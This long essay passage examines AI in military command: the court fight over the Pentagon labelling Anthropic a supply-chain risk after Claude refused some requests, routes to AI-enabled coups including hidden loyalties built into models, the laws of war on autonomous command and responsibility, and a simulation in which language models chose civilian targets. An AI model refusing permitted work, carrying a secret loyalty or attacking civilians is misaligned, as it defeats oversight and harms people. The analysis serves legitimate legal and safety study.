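In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government under a law that focuses on adversaries who might sabotage a system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under a different, broader law. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, explains that this second law covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

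Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that, in her view, a supplier open about the limits it enforces isn't the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The need for political authority gives the Pentagon a real case. If skill doesn't entitle an AI to decide how a country fights, then building the AI doesn't entitle a company like Anthropic, whose executives nobody elected, to decide it either. Commanders also need to know that software will work when they need it. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

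Anthropic can answer that declining to sell something is different from commanding forces. The American manufacturer Textron gained no authority over the Air Force when it stopped making cluster bombs in 2016. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly, and its doubts about the models' reliability were an engineering claim that the Pentagon could test. The comparison with Textron is limited, though, because a model, unlike a bomb, can still apply its maker's restrictions when a military headquarters uses it.

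The June memorandum supported the government's position. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct against its policies, and it allows waivers of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that the memorandum's ban on suppliers disabling military AI applies even if the suppliers have safety concerns. In May, the government announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, so it also has alternatives.

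The government has a better claim than the vendor to set the limits, but that claim comes from the law, and "any lawful use" leaves much undecided where Congress has written little. The reasoning that favours the president over a company also favours a statute over the president's memorandum. That reasoning doesn't settle whether the government may punish a company for refusing, which is what the two courts were arguing about.

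### People who can refuse

The Pentagon complained that Claude might refuse. Soldiers might refuse too, and political freedom has sometimes depended on it. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within days. But soldiers' refusal is an unreliable check. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the order.

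Soldiers have a legal duty to disobey some orders, and the possibility that they will refuse also makes coups harder. Anyone planning a coup has to persuade many people and can't be sure beforehand which of them will obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing work that now requires many people to cooperate. They describe three routes. A head of government could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him. Someone with access to a system's development could build in a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

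Suppose a president orders twenty captains to turn their guns on the capital, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty obey is about 12 per cent. If the captains are replaced with twenty copies of one AI that has the same 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all obey rises to about 90 per cent, because the copies will probably all do the same thing. Real captains aren't independent, since they watch each other, and one refusal rarely stops a coup. But Nichols, an Air Force officer who wants units made up largely of AI agents, makes the same point about failure, noting that a flaw in a shared model can affect a thousand agents, unlike one soldier's bad day.

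His proposal would give each such unit ten people, including a commander, a lawyer and five non-commissioned officers. He would start with intelligence and cyber operations, exclude physical force, and keep records of every order. These are sensible precautions against accidents, but they leave only ten people in each unit who could refuse an order.

Engineers might build an AI that refuses unlawful orders more reliably than human officers do. It wouldn't fear prison or want promotion, and twenty copies that always refused would be safer than twenty captains who might obey out of fear. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want AI systems that follow the law and won't assist a coup. A force made up of such systems could even make some coups harder. Officers have carried out many coups, and a colonel couldn't use tanks in one if they took orders only through lawful channels.

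Orders for a coup are seldom presented as such. A president who wants to close the legislature will declare an emergency and produce a legal opinion, and the AI would have to judge a disputed question before any court had ruled on it. Who can retrain the AI also matters a great deal. The White House wants military AI to be "steerable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. That is reasonable to want from a tool, but it also means that whoever controls the training can remove the AI's refusals, including the ones that protect the constitution.

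If a vendor locked the refusals in place, power would only move to the vendor, whose staff could build in a hidden loyalty to themselves. Splitting control among the military, the legislature and outside auditors would be safer, if none of them could change the system alone. This would be slow, and nobody has tried it on a fleet. Until someone does, even a navy that completely trusted its AI admiral would have a reason to keep human crews on some of its ships.

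## What does the law require of the person in command?

Three bodies of law apply to the fleet in the strait. The law on resorting to force determines whether the government may fight. The law of armed conflict governs how its forces fight, whoever started the war. Domestic law determines who may give those forces orders and when they must refuse. None of them has a rule against an AI commanding, but most of the duties they impose fall on people, and it is hard to see who would perform those duties if software were in charge.

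| Source | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter (1945) | No force against another state, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval | All UN members |
| Third Geneva Convention (1949) | A responsible commander, if captured militia members are to count as prisoners of war | Practically every state |
| First Additional Protocol (1977) | A responsible command (Article 43) and precautions before an attack (Article 57) | More than 170 states, including Britain, France, Australia, China and Russia, but not the United States |
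| Customary law, built from what states do because they think the law requires it | Among other things, no attacks on civilians and no disproportionate attacks | All states |
| American military law | Obedience to lawful orders and refusal of clearly unlawful ones | American forces |

The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol, mainly because of a clause on non-state groups, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The country accepts the ban on disproportionate attacks as customary law, so its failure to ratify matters less in the strait than the table suggests. Russia is still a party, although in 2019 President Vladimir Putin moved to end its acceptance of the protocol's fact-finding commission.

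### Whether to fight

The UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law also requires force in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) explains how lawyers apply those conditions. Force is necessary if the state has no reasonable alternative, though it needn't try sanctions or talks that it could reasonably expect to fail. Most scholars judge proportionality by comparing the response with what it would take to stop the attack, rather than with the size of the attack.

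In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled on a case much like the one in the strait. A mine in the Persian Gulf had badly damaged an American warship in 1988 without killing anyone. American forces responded with an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The court considered the operation as a whole, instead of taking each attack separately, and held that force on that scale was disproportionate.

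Proportionality in self-defence differs from proportionality in attack, which compares the expected civilian harm from a particular attack with its military advantage. The self-defence test covers the whole response for as long as it lasts, and it counts damage to the enemy's forces and to neighbouring states as well as to civilians. Software that checked forty strikes one at a time could correctly pass each one even if the forty together exceeded what self-defence allows.

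Roscini thinks AI could help governments forecast whether an attacker will strike again, whether measures short of force would work, and how much damage a response would do. He doubts that anyone could turn "reasonable" or "excessive" into computer code. Current language models don't need such code, but their answers would still depend on how much risk of another attack a state should accept to keep a war small, which no legal text specifies.

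He also raises two practical problems. Before responding with force, a state normally has to demand that the attacker stop, unless the demand would be pointless. It must also end its response if the Security Council takes effective measures. An AI with authority to start a war would therefore have to make the demand itself or leave a person time to make it, and someone would need to be able to halt the response later.

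### The machine as the president's delegate

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, suggests that a system that starts a war in self-defence may be the president's delegate. In an interview that UVA Law reposted as *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she points out that President Dwight Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons. More recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without asking first. Such delegations can weaken civilian command, produce actions the president didn't intend and hide who made the decision. It is unclear how far the constitution allows them or Congress may limit them.

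Eisenhower's delegation is an imperfect precedent for delegating to a machine, because each of the seven could have declined to launch. American statutes don't settle the matter either. They let the president delegate his statutory functions to department heads and Senate-confirmed officials, which rules out software, but they don't limit any other power he may have to delegate. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks suggested in a 2026 lecture there that Congress require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI in national security, with the laws on covert action as a model. That would at least identify who decided to switch the system on.

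Such a system might also start a war by mistake. Suppose one country's drone boats use sonar to inspect another's. The second country's boats jam the sonar, the first country's software treats the jamming as hostile and fires warning shots, and the second country's boats respond with a missile, though nobody in either government chose to fight. In a policy brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), Deeks concludes that errors like this would probably break international law, unless the state had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or had some other recognised excuse. It would be hard to call the mistake reasonable if the navy had never tested its boats against another country's drones.

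The brief urges senior leaders to give clear instructions on whether domestic law lets them delegate force to autonomous systems. Deeks also warns that an adversary may forgive a human's error more readily than a machine's. If so, a machine as accurate as a person would still be more dangerous to use, because its mistakes would be more likely to bring retaliation.

### "A person responsible for his subordinates"

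The Third Geneva Convention comes closest to a treaty rule against AI commanders. Under it, members of militias and resistance groups qualify as prisoners of war only if their group meets four conditions, including "being commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates". That wording dates from the nineteenth century, when there was no need to specify that the commander must be human.

The convention lists a state's regular armed forces separately and doesn't require them to have a responsible commander. Many lawyers think the drafters assumed they had one. In 2002, American government lawyers relied partly on this condition when they argued that captured Taliban fighters, who were then in effect Afghanistan's army, didn't qualify as prisoners of war. A state that captured sailors from a fleet under an AI admiral could make the same argument.

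Article 43 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state's armed forces, regular and irregular, to be "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates" and to have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict. The article refers to a command rather than a person, so a lawyer might argue that a headquarters run by software qualifies if it reports to the government.

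This reading is somewhat persuasive, because software could monitor crews for misconduct, perhaps more thoroughly than an officer, and report what it found. But a responsible command must also answer for its subordinates, which requires a human officer above the software. Article 43 therefore seems to allow AI to give orders within a force, provided that a responsible person is above it in the chain of command and can enforce discipline.

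The crews could lose an important legal protection. Members of a state's armed forces have the right to take part in fighting, so an enemy may hold them as prisoners but may not try them for murder merely because they fought. A tribunal would probably look for a responsible human somewhere in the defence ministry before it took that protection from thousands of sailors. But the sailors would be relying on the tribunal's generosity, in a case that a clearer chain of command would have prevented.

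### Eight deaths at a fish market

Article 57 of the protocol places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break these rules.

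How much a commander must do depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". When Algeria joined the protocol, it declared that the word means feasible given the circumstances and "the information and means available at the time", according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. AI could therefore add to a commander's duties. If a fleet has software that maps where civilians are hour by hour, an admiral who doesn't consult it may have failed to do everything feasible.

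In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, the admiral's staff has found two missile launchers beside a fish market on the mainland. A convoy will pass at dawn tomorrow, and if the launchers survive, they have an even chance of hitting a ship. A destroyer can attack them at noon today, while a drone has them in view, or at three in the morning, when the market will be almost empty but the launchers may have moved.

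| Estimate | Attack at noon | Attack at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the launchers are still there | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of destroying them if they are there | 90% | 90% |
| Overall chance of destroying them | 90% | 54% |
| Remaining chance of a hit on a ship | 5% | 23% |
| Civilians within range of the blast | 40 | 5 |
| Chance of death for each of them | 20% | 20% |
| Expected civilian deaths if the destroyer fires | 8 | 1 |

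All of these are estimates that an AI could supply, along with error bars. The error bars matter because, if the estimate is forty people at the market, the true number might be ten or a hundred.

The admiral then has to decide whether waiting is feasible. Waiting would spare about seven people, but it would raise the chance of a hit on a ship from 5 to 23 per cent. The duty to minimise civilian harm doesn't require commanders to give up the purpose of an attack, and no rule fixes how much extra risk to the convoy they have to accept.

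Each attack must also pass the proportionality test by itself. A noon attack would cut the chance of a hit from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, but would be expected to kill eight civilians. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths a given reduction in risk can justify. The answer may depend on whether the ship most at risk is a grain carrier or the frigate that protects the whole convoy from missiles, and on whether the admiral should count people who go hungry after the market burns down.

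Lawyers judge the decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The chapter *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* notes that this standard is relatively subjective and leaves commanders a significant margin. Two reasonable admirals could disagree about the noon attack and both stay within the law. If the estimate were 300 deaths instead of eight, no reasonable admiral could order it. Software could be very useful in such extreme cases by blocking orders for attacks that hardly any commander would defend.

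An AI that predicted how most experienced commanders would judge the noon attack could be a useful adviser, but the standard applies to the commander's own decision. The noon attack must also pass the wider test of self-defence, because it would hit the mainland. An admiral can't tell from the table whether it passes, because the table contains nothing about the rest of the war.

Speed makes all of this harder. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a hypothetical case in which an officer has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. An ally's AI has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, and the officer's lawyer has thirty seconds to advise. The reasonable commander test still applies, but according to the article no published Australian doctrine explains how to apply it to such a recommendation. The officer has to ask the lawyer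 whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, although an Australian commander answers to Australian law whatever standard the ally has built into the software.

The score of 0.94 would help with only part of the decision. It presumably measures how likely the software is to have identified the target correctly, and it would not help the commander judge whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive.

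### Whose orders must a sailor obey?

Domestic law is more specific about who gives orders. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for American forces, makes it an offence to disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer, or another lawful order from "a member of the armed forces" whom one has a duty to obey. Software is neither an officer nor a member, and it can't become an officer under present law because regular commissions go to citizens of good moral character who are physically fit for service.

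A sailor who ignored an instruction that came only from an AI would therefore probably not have disobeyed anyone. The navy could easily get around this by having a captain order the crew to carry out the system's instructions, so that a sailor who refused would be disobeying the captain. Such an order would be unremarkable for steering a safe course through a minefield. It is much less clear that a captain could lawfully order the crew to attack whatever the system selects for the next six months, since the captain would not know what they would be attacking.

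The crew may also have trouble knowing who authorized an instruction. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, observe that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to act on a network, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. A destroyer could therefore receive an order that has a valid digital signature but that no officer authorized.

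Subordinates must sometimes disobey orders. American military law presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so anyone who refuses one takes a risk. But obedience is no defence if the subordinate knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* cites an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order.

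The best-known case at sea is that of the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*, which a German submarine sank in 1918. The submarine's commander then had the lifeboats shelled to get rid of witnesses. He escaped trial, but in 1921 a court in Leipzig convicted two of his lieutenants, because everyone in the navy knew that killing people in lifeboats was against the law.

A crew in the strait that could see survivors in the water would have the same duty to refuse whether the order came from an admiral or through a machine. But sailors can best carry out that duty when they can see the crime from the deck. Sailors who launch a missile at coordinates a hundred miles inland can't see the fish market, and they have to trust that someone has checked the target. They could ask a human superior and judge the answer partly by the superior's manner. A language model would also answer, but its tone would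 be a poor guide to whether anyone had checked.

The duty also covers only clear cases. Reasonable commanders could disagree about the noon attack, so a sailor would have no legal ground for refusing to join it. If every day for a month an AI admiral accepted slightly more civilian harm than proportionality allows, its crews would have to carry out nearly all of those attacks. Crews can refuse to commit atrocities, but the law relies on the commander to avoid ordinary errors of judgement.

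Domestic law would be the easiest of these barriers to remove. Congress could pass a statute requiring sailors to obey a certified system, but American forces would still have to comply with the Geneva Conventions and customary law.

### Does the law forbid autonomous command?

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the law of armed conflict, holds that the law's duties rest on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that they can't transfer those duties to a machine. It infers that users must be able to foresee and limit what an autonomous weapon will do, and it wants a new treaty to guarantee this. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that more than 70 countries also supported a new treaty. The United States opposed one and preferred voluntary commitments.

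According to the US *Law of War Manual*, the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, not weapons. The Pentagon concludes that a weapon doesn't have to make legal judgements, such as whether an attack is proportionate. The person using it must make them, and can do so before switching it on.

That is a good defence of the frigate's missile system. An admiral who confines it to an empty area of sea until dawn can estimate in advance that the danger to civilians is close to zero. The admiral decides on the attack, and the machine carries it out later. A sinking caused by a software fault would raise hard questions about blame, but a person would clearly have been in a position to weigh the risks.

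The same argument is a serious problem for an AI commander, because if only persons have the duties, a person has to perform them. Suppose a government appoints an AI admiral in January, tells it to keep the strait open for a year and puts no officer over it. In June the software finds the launchers by the fish market and orders the noon attack. The people who appointed it didn't know about the launchers or the market, so none of them verified the target or weighed the eight deaths. Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack, and no person did either.

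The most promising legal case for autonomous command is that the law also binds states. If an AI's attacks were always lawful in substance, it would be odd to call the state a lawbreaker merely because no human had done the weighing. One might even read "those who plan or decide" to include software acting for the state. The case will be stronger if tests show that models apply the rules more reliably than officers do. But it requires replacing duties of care with a standard based on results. States have shown no sign of agreeing to that, and the change would still leave Article 43's requirement of a responsible command unmet.

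Another reply, that the appointment in January was itself the decision to attack, stretches the law's wording too far for a year-long mission but becomes more plausible as the limits get tighter. If an admiral approves a list of ten batteries, checks what surrounds each one and lets software choose the order of attack over the next six hours, a person has made most of the judgements that the law requires. That limited form of autonomous command is probably lawful as long as somebody watches for changes, such as a crowd arriving at the market.

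The law therefore doesn't forbid every kind of autonomous command, and the treaty that the Red Cross wants might not change this much. The proposals deal with weapons, so they could fail to cover software that directs crewed ships, just as the Pentagon's directive does. Existing law does seem to rule out a force whose attacks no person has judged and whose conduct no person is responsible for. A government could try to avoid the problem by naming an officer as the AI admiral's superior. That officer would have to know about the fish market before the destroyer fired, and have enough time and authority to stop the attack.

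## Who would answer for an unlawful order given by an AI?

If a government named an officer as the AI admiral's superior, a court would have someone to try, but holding the post isn't a crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are guilty of their subordinates' crimes only if they failed to prevent or punish those crimes, and software probably can't commit a crime. Liability is therefore stronger when a person still makes the decision than when an AI runs a campaign alone.

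### What a prosecutor has to prove

Command responsibility covers superiors who fail in their duty "by doing nothing to prevent or punish" war crimes by subordinates, as the ICRC, the Red Cross committee, puts it. A prosecutor normally has to prove four things:

1. Subordinates committed a crime.
2. The superior had effective control over them, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crime, whatever the superior's formal rank.
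3. The superior knew about the crime or had reason to know.
4. The superior failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) also requires the crime to have happened "as a result" of the superior's failure. The Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* notes some doubt about whether other courts must find this link.

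The modern doctrine owes much to the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. His troops massacred civilians, more than 25,000 of them in Batangas province alone, according to the charges. Prosecutors didn't claim that he had ordered the killings, but an American military commission convicted him of failing to control his men and sentenced him to death, according to Justia. A US Supreme Court majority upheld the charge in *In re Yamashita* (1946) because a commander must take the measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances.

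Two justices dissented. Frank Murphy objected that American forces had wrecked Yamashita's communications and then condemned him for losing control of his army. Wiley Rutledge, whose dissent PHDN reproduces, complained that the majority never stated whether a commander had to know about the crimes to be guilty. Later treaties settled that question in different ways.

| Source | What the superior must have known | What the superior must have done |
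|---|---|---|
| Yamashita (1946) | Left unclear | Measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances |
| First Additional Protocol, Article 86 (1977) | Knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion | All feasible measures |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a), for military commanders (1998) | Knew, or should have known | All necessary and reasonable measures |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b), for other superiors (1998) | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated crimes | All necessary and reasonable measures |

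The legal tests can give different results when an admiral doesn't read the reports. Suppose software directing part of the fleet starts ordering attacks on inhabited buildings and records the orders in its log. If the log is in the admiral's inbox, the admiral had the information, which is enough under ICRC's *Article 86* (1977). If nobody forwarded the log but a careful admiral would have asked for it, the Protocol's test probably isn't met, though the military test in Public.Law's *Rome Statute* still could be. A civilian defence minister would be harder to hold liable than the admiral, because the wording reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* would require proof that the minister deliberately ignored clear warnings.

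The ICC's most important ruling on a commander's duties made commanders harder to convict. Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement that sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002. In 2016 trial judges convicted him of murders, rapes and pillaging that the troops committed, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, according to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018).

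The ICC (2018) held that Article 28 does not impose strict liability. Commanders can't be blamed for failing to do what they had no power to do. They may consider how a measure would affect their operations, and may choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to work. The majority also thought the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for Bemba to investigate troops in a foreign country. The two dissenters thought the majority had accepted his arguments uncritically, since he couldn't point to any investigation he had tried and found impossible.

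The United States, China and Russia haven't joined the ICC, so their officers would mostly face courts at home. National law is patchy even among members. The Case Matrix Network counted at least 16 that had adopted all or many of the requirements for military commanders, and at least 50 other states with some provision for punishing commanders.

### An order signed in twenty seconds

Suppose the AI drafts the order for the noon attack on the launchers beside the fish market, but doesn't show the market on the screen. An officer signs the draft after reading it for twenty seconds, without understanding how the software chose the target, and the attack kills eight people.

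The officer gave the order, so a prosecutor can charge the officer directly, without relying on command responsibility. The difficulty is intent, because this officer didn't know the market existed. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, in Public.Law's text, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

If the officer had read on the screen that three hundred people were at the market and signed anyway, the officer could hardly claim ignorance. An officer who suspects that something is missing and signs without looking is harder to classify. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić's campaign against Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. ICC judges have generally read Article 30 more strictly, so signing without looking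 could be a war crime in one court and not in another.

Standing orders could make recklessness easier to prove. The Cove proposes that a military lawyer ask the commander five questions before an AI-recommended strike, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. An officer who skipped that question would have trouble explaining why, while one who asked it and received a wrong answer would have a good defence.

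Wood and Rebera point out that using an opaque system may still be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to dangerous outcomes. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, but far less severely than murder. If the officer lacked the intent required for a war crime, the officer's superior might escape liability altogether, because no subordinate committed a war crime.

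### Six hours within limits

Suppose the admiral who let software order attacks on ten approved batteries over six hours also set a limit on expected civilian deaths. In the third hour, families take shelter in a warehouse beside one of the batteries. The software fails to count them and orders a destroyer to fire.

Effective control is easy to show if the admiral could have cancelled the order. In one respect, the admiral has more control over the software than over human captains, because the admiral can switch it off. But if the enemy had jammed the radio link, the admiral may have had no power to stop the attack. Under the Bemba ruling, a prosecutor would then have to focus on the decision to start a system that might become impossible to stop.

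Whether the admiral should have known the risk depends on how the software had behaved before. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three language models, all of which chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These were general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced, so the results are weak evidence about a fleet's own software. But if the navy had run a similar test on its own system and found similar behaviour, a court could conclude that the admiral should have known the risk, even if he or she had not opened the report.

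The Bemba judgment gives the admiral considerable discretion over which measures to take. After one bad attack, the admiral might lower the software's limit on civilian deaths instead of switching it off, which would leave the convoy exposed. That would be lawful if the admiral could reasonably expect it to work. If engineers then botched the change, the admiral would not necessarily be at fault, since the appeal judges held that poor execution doesn't by itself make a commander's measures inadequate. The duty to punish makes little sense for software, and the nearest equivalent is to investigate, retrain or remove it.

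The prosecution's biggest problem is that a subordinate may not have committed any crime. The destroyer's crew thought they were firing at a lawful target. The software lacks the intent that Article 30 requires, and that article applies to persons. The commander's duty under the Protocol likewise covers members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control", according to Guide to Humanitarian Law's *duty of commanders*. A court could try to treat the software as a subordinate, but the Rome Statute requires judges to read the definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy.

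Article 28 is an exception to the usual requirement of intent, so an admiral who should have known that a captain was murdering civilians, and did nothing, can go to prison. The same rule probably wouldn't apply if software was ordering the killings, unless the crews or someone else committed a crime. Replacing captains with software would therefore reduce the admiral's legal risk without making civilians safer.

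Courts can partly solve this problem by treating the software as the admiral's weapon. If the admiral learns that the software can't detect people in warehouses and still leaves it running among warehouses, more deaths will happen in the ordinary course of events. The admiral could then be guilty of the second attack, but not of the first.

The ordinary doctrine also still applies to obvious atrocities. If a crew shot survivors in the water on the software's orders, the admiral would answer for it in the usual way.

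### A year with nobody reviewing orders

Suppose an AI admiral is appointed for a year with no officer reviewing its orders, and by June it is accepting far more civilian deaths than the law allows.

An AI commander's only human superior may be the minister who appointed it. Dismissing the AI is a form of control, but it is slow and drastic, and might leave the fleet without a commander in the middle of a war. If no one reads the logs, no person has the information that Article 86 requires for a superior to be responsible. Liability is even harder to establish under the more lenient test for civilians, because a minister can't consciously disregard reports that never arrived. A head of government who personally ran the war might count as acting as a military commander and face the stricter test, but a minister who had handed the campaign to software could deny having acted as one.

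A prosecutor might rely on Yamashita. The majority wrote that the law of war presupposes "control of the operations of war by commanders". A government that gave up that control on purpose has a much weaker excuse than a general whose enemy destroyed it, so Murphy's objection wouldn't protect it. The prosecutor's argument is good, but it still requires crimes by subordinates, and most of the crews had no way to recognise what they were part of.

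The only remaining basis for holding someone responsible is the decision to appoint the AI, which was made when people knew least about the attacks. The minister who signed the appointment could be guilty of what followed if tests in January had shown that the AI would attack civilians. But if the tests looked good, nobody had the knowledge that a conviction requires.

### The responsibility gap

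Philosophers raised this problem before armies had the relevant software. Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) starts from the ordinary rule that whoever makes or operates a machine is responsible for what it does, because that person can control and predict it. But a machine that keeps learning in use may start to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame.

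Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought it would be unfair to blame an autonomous weapon's programmers if they had warned that it would act unpredictably, or to blame commanders if the weapon, rather than their order, determined who died. Blaming the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer punishment. Sparrow therefore concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

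The claim about commanders is the weak point. People who take unreasonable risks, such as drunk drivers, deserve blame for the results even when they couldn't predict the details. If the risk was reasonable, a death may be a terrible accident that nobody deserves punishment for, as when a shell lands short. On this view, most of the gap in responsibility disappears, because blame depends on whether it was reasonable to switch the machine on.

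In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, since they decide whether to deploy it. Being in command can therefore make them morally responsible for that harm, even if they don't choose each target.

But an admiral can have control of an AI without knowing enough to be guilty of a crime. Suppose tests show that the AI wrongly attacks civilians once in every 1,000 attacks, and the admiral expects 2,000 attacks. About two are likely to be wrongful, and the chance of at least one is 86 per cent if the errors are independent. Morally, the admiral has accepted those deaths and ought to be able to justify them. Legally, the admiral looks more like an artillery officer who knows that some shells will go astray than like someone who targets a market.

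Filler goes further and argues that any gap in responsibility comes from what institutions choose to allow, not from the technology. His example is that a navy relieves a captain of command after a negligent collision even if he was asleep at the time. The American navy did this in 2017, after the destroyer *Fitzgerald* hit a container ship while its captain was in his cabin and seven sailors drowned. It later dropped the criminal charges against him. A navy can make someone answer for everything an AI does by ending careers, even when it can't prove a crime.

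That solution can be unfair. If an officer supervises software that acts too fast to follow, firing the officer after each disaster mainly protects the people who bought it. Filler himself warns that senior leaders may claim ignorance while their subordinates are held accountable.

### Compensation, deterrence and blame

States answer for their armed forces whether or not anyone goes to prison. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state liable to pay compensation for violations by "persons forming part of its armed forces". Under the general law of state responsibility, the navy is an organ of the state, so what it does with its software counts as the state's conduct, even if the state objects that software isn't a person. Article 25 of the Rome Statute, in Public.Law's text, leaves this responsibility intact.

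Compensation from a state is hard to collect. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for a war that had ended almost twenty years earlier. Families usually can't bring such cases themselves. The same court held in 2012 that Germany was immune from lawsuits in Italian courts over Nazi war crimes, and American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime.

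Rebecca Crootof proposed a new form of liability in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong that leads to compensation instead of punishment. A punch can be both a crime and a tort, but war has had well-developed law only for crimes. Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Under her proposal, a state would have to pay for these serious violations even if no individual was guilty.

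| Remedy | Compensation | Deterrence | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the deploying officer responsible | Almost none, since officers can't pay for a war | Strong if convictions are likely | Yes, if the officer took an unreasonable risk |
| State responsibility under existing law | Possible, but slow and rare | Weak | Falls on the state as a whole |
| War torts | The main purpose | Depends on the size of the payments | Little, because a state can owe money without any person being guilty |

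After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, about $250,000 each, without admitting legal liability. At that rate, the eight deaths at the fish market would cost $2 million, which is roughly the price of the cruise missile that killed them and an amount a navy would barely notice. Payments for war torts would have to be much larger to change which software a government buys, and the same governments that would pay them would have to agree to the treaty.

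### How often do human commanders answer?

These arguments may hold AI to a standard that human command doesn't meet. After American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, military courts convicted only Lieutenant William Calley, who spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly under house arrest. They acquitted his captain, Ernest Medina. Bemba, the first person the ICC convicted as a commander, was acquitted on appeal. The captain of the *Vincennes* later received a medal for his service in command of the ship.

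The requirement of intent also protects people who make mistakes when no AI is involved. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged nobody with a crime, on the grounds that none of them had known they were attacking a hospital. The officer who signs in twenty seconds would be in much the same position.

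The objection is largely right about convictions. If very few commanders go to prison now, replacing them with software would barely change that number. If the software carried out half as many unlawful attacks, people living near the fish market might reasonably prefer it to a human admiral who was answerable in theory.

Commanders can be held to account without going to prison. The 16 people disciplined after Kunduz faced penalties that could damage or end a career, and other officers could see that. An investigator could also ask them what they had seen and why they fired. Enforcement against human commanders is weak, but a government could prosecute more of them if it had better evidence and more political will. If an AI had run a campaign alone, the government would first need to find someone to charge.

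AI could help with the evidence. Filler notes that software can record the information it considered and the options it rejected more objectively than a tired officer would remember them. A log showing that an admiral received three warnings and dismissed each in four seconds would settle the kind of argument over what a commander knew that took up years of the Bemba case. Where officers still set limits or approve orders, AI might therefore make commanders easier to convict, if the military keeps the logs and hands them over.

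## How do AI models behave when they play national leaders and commanders?

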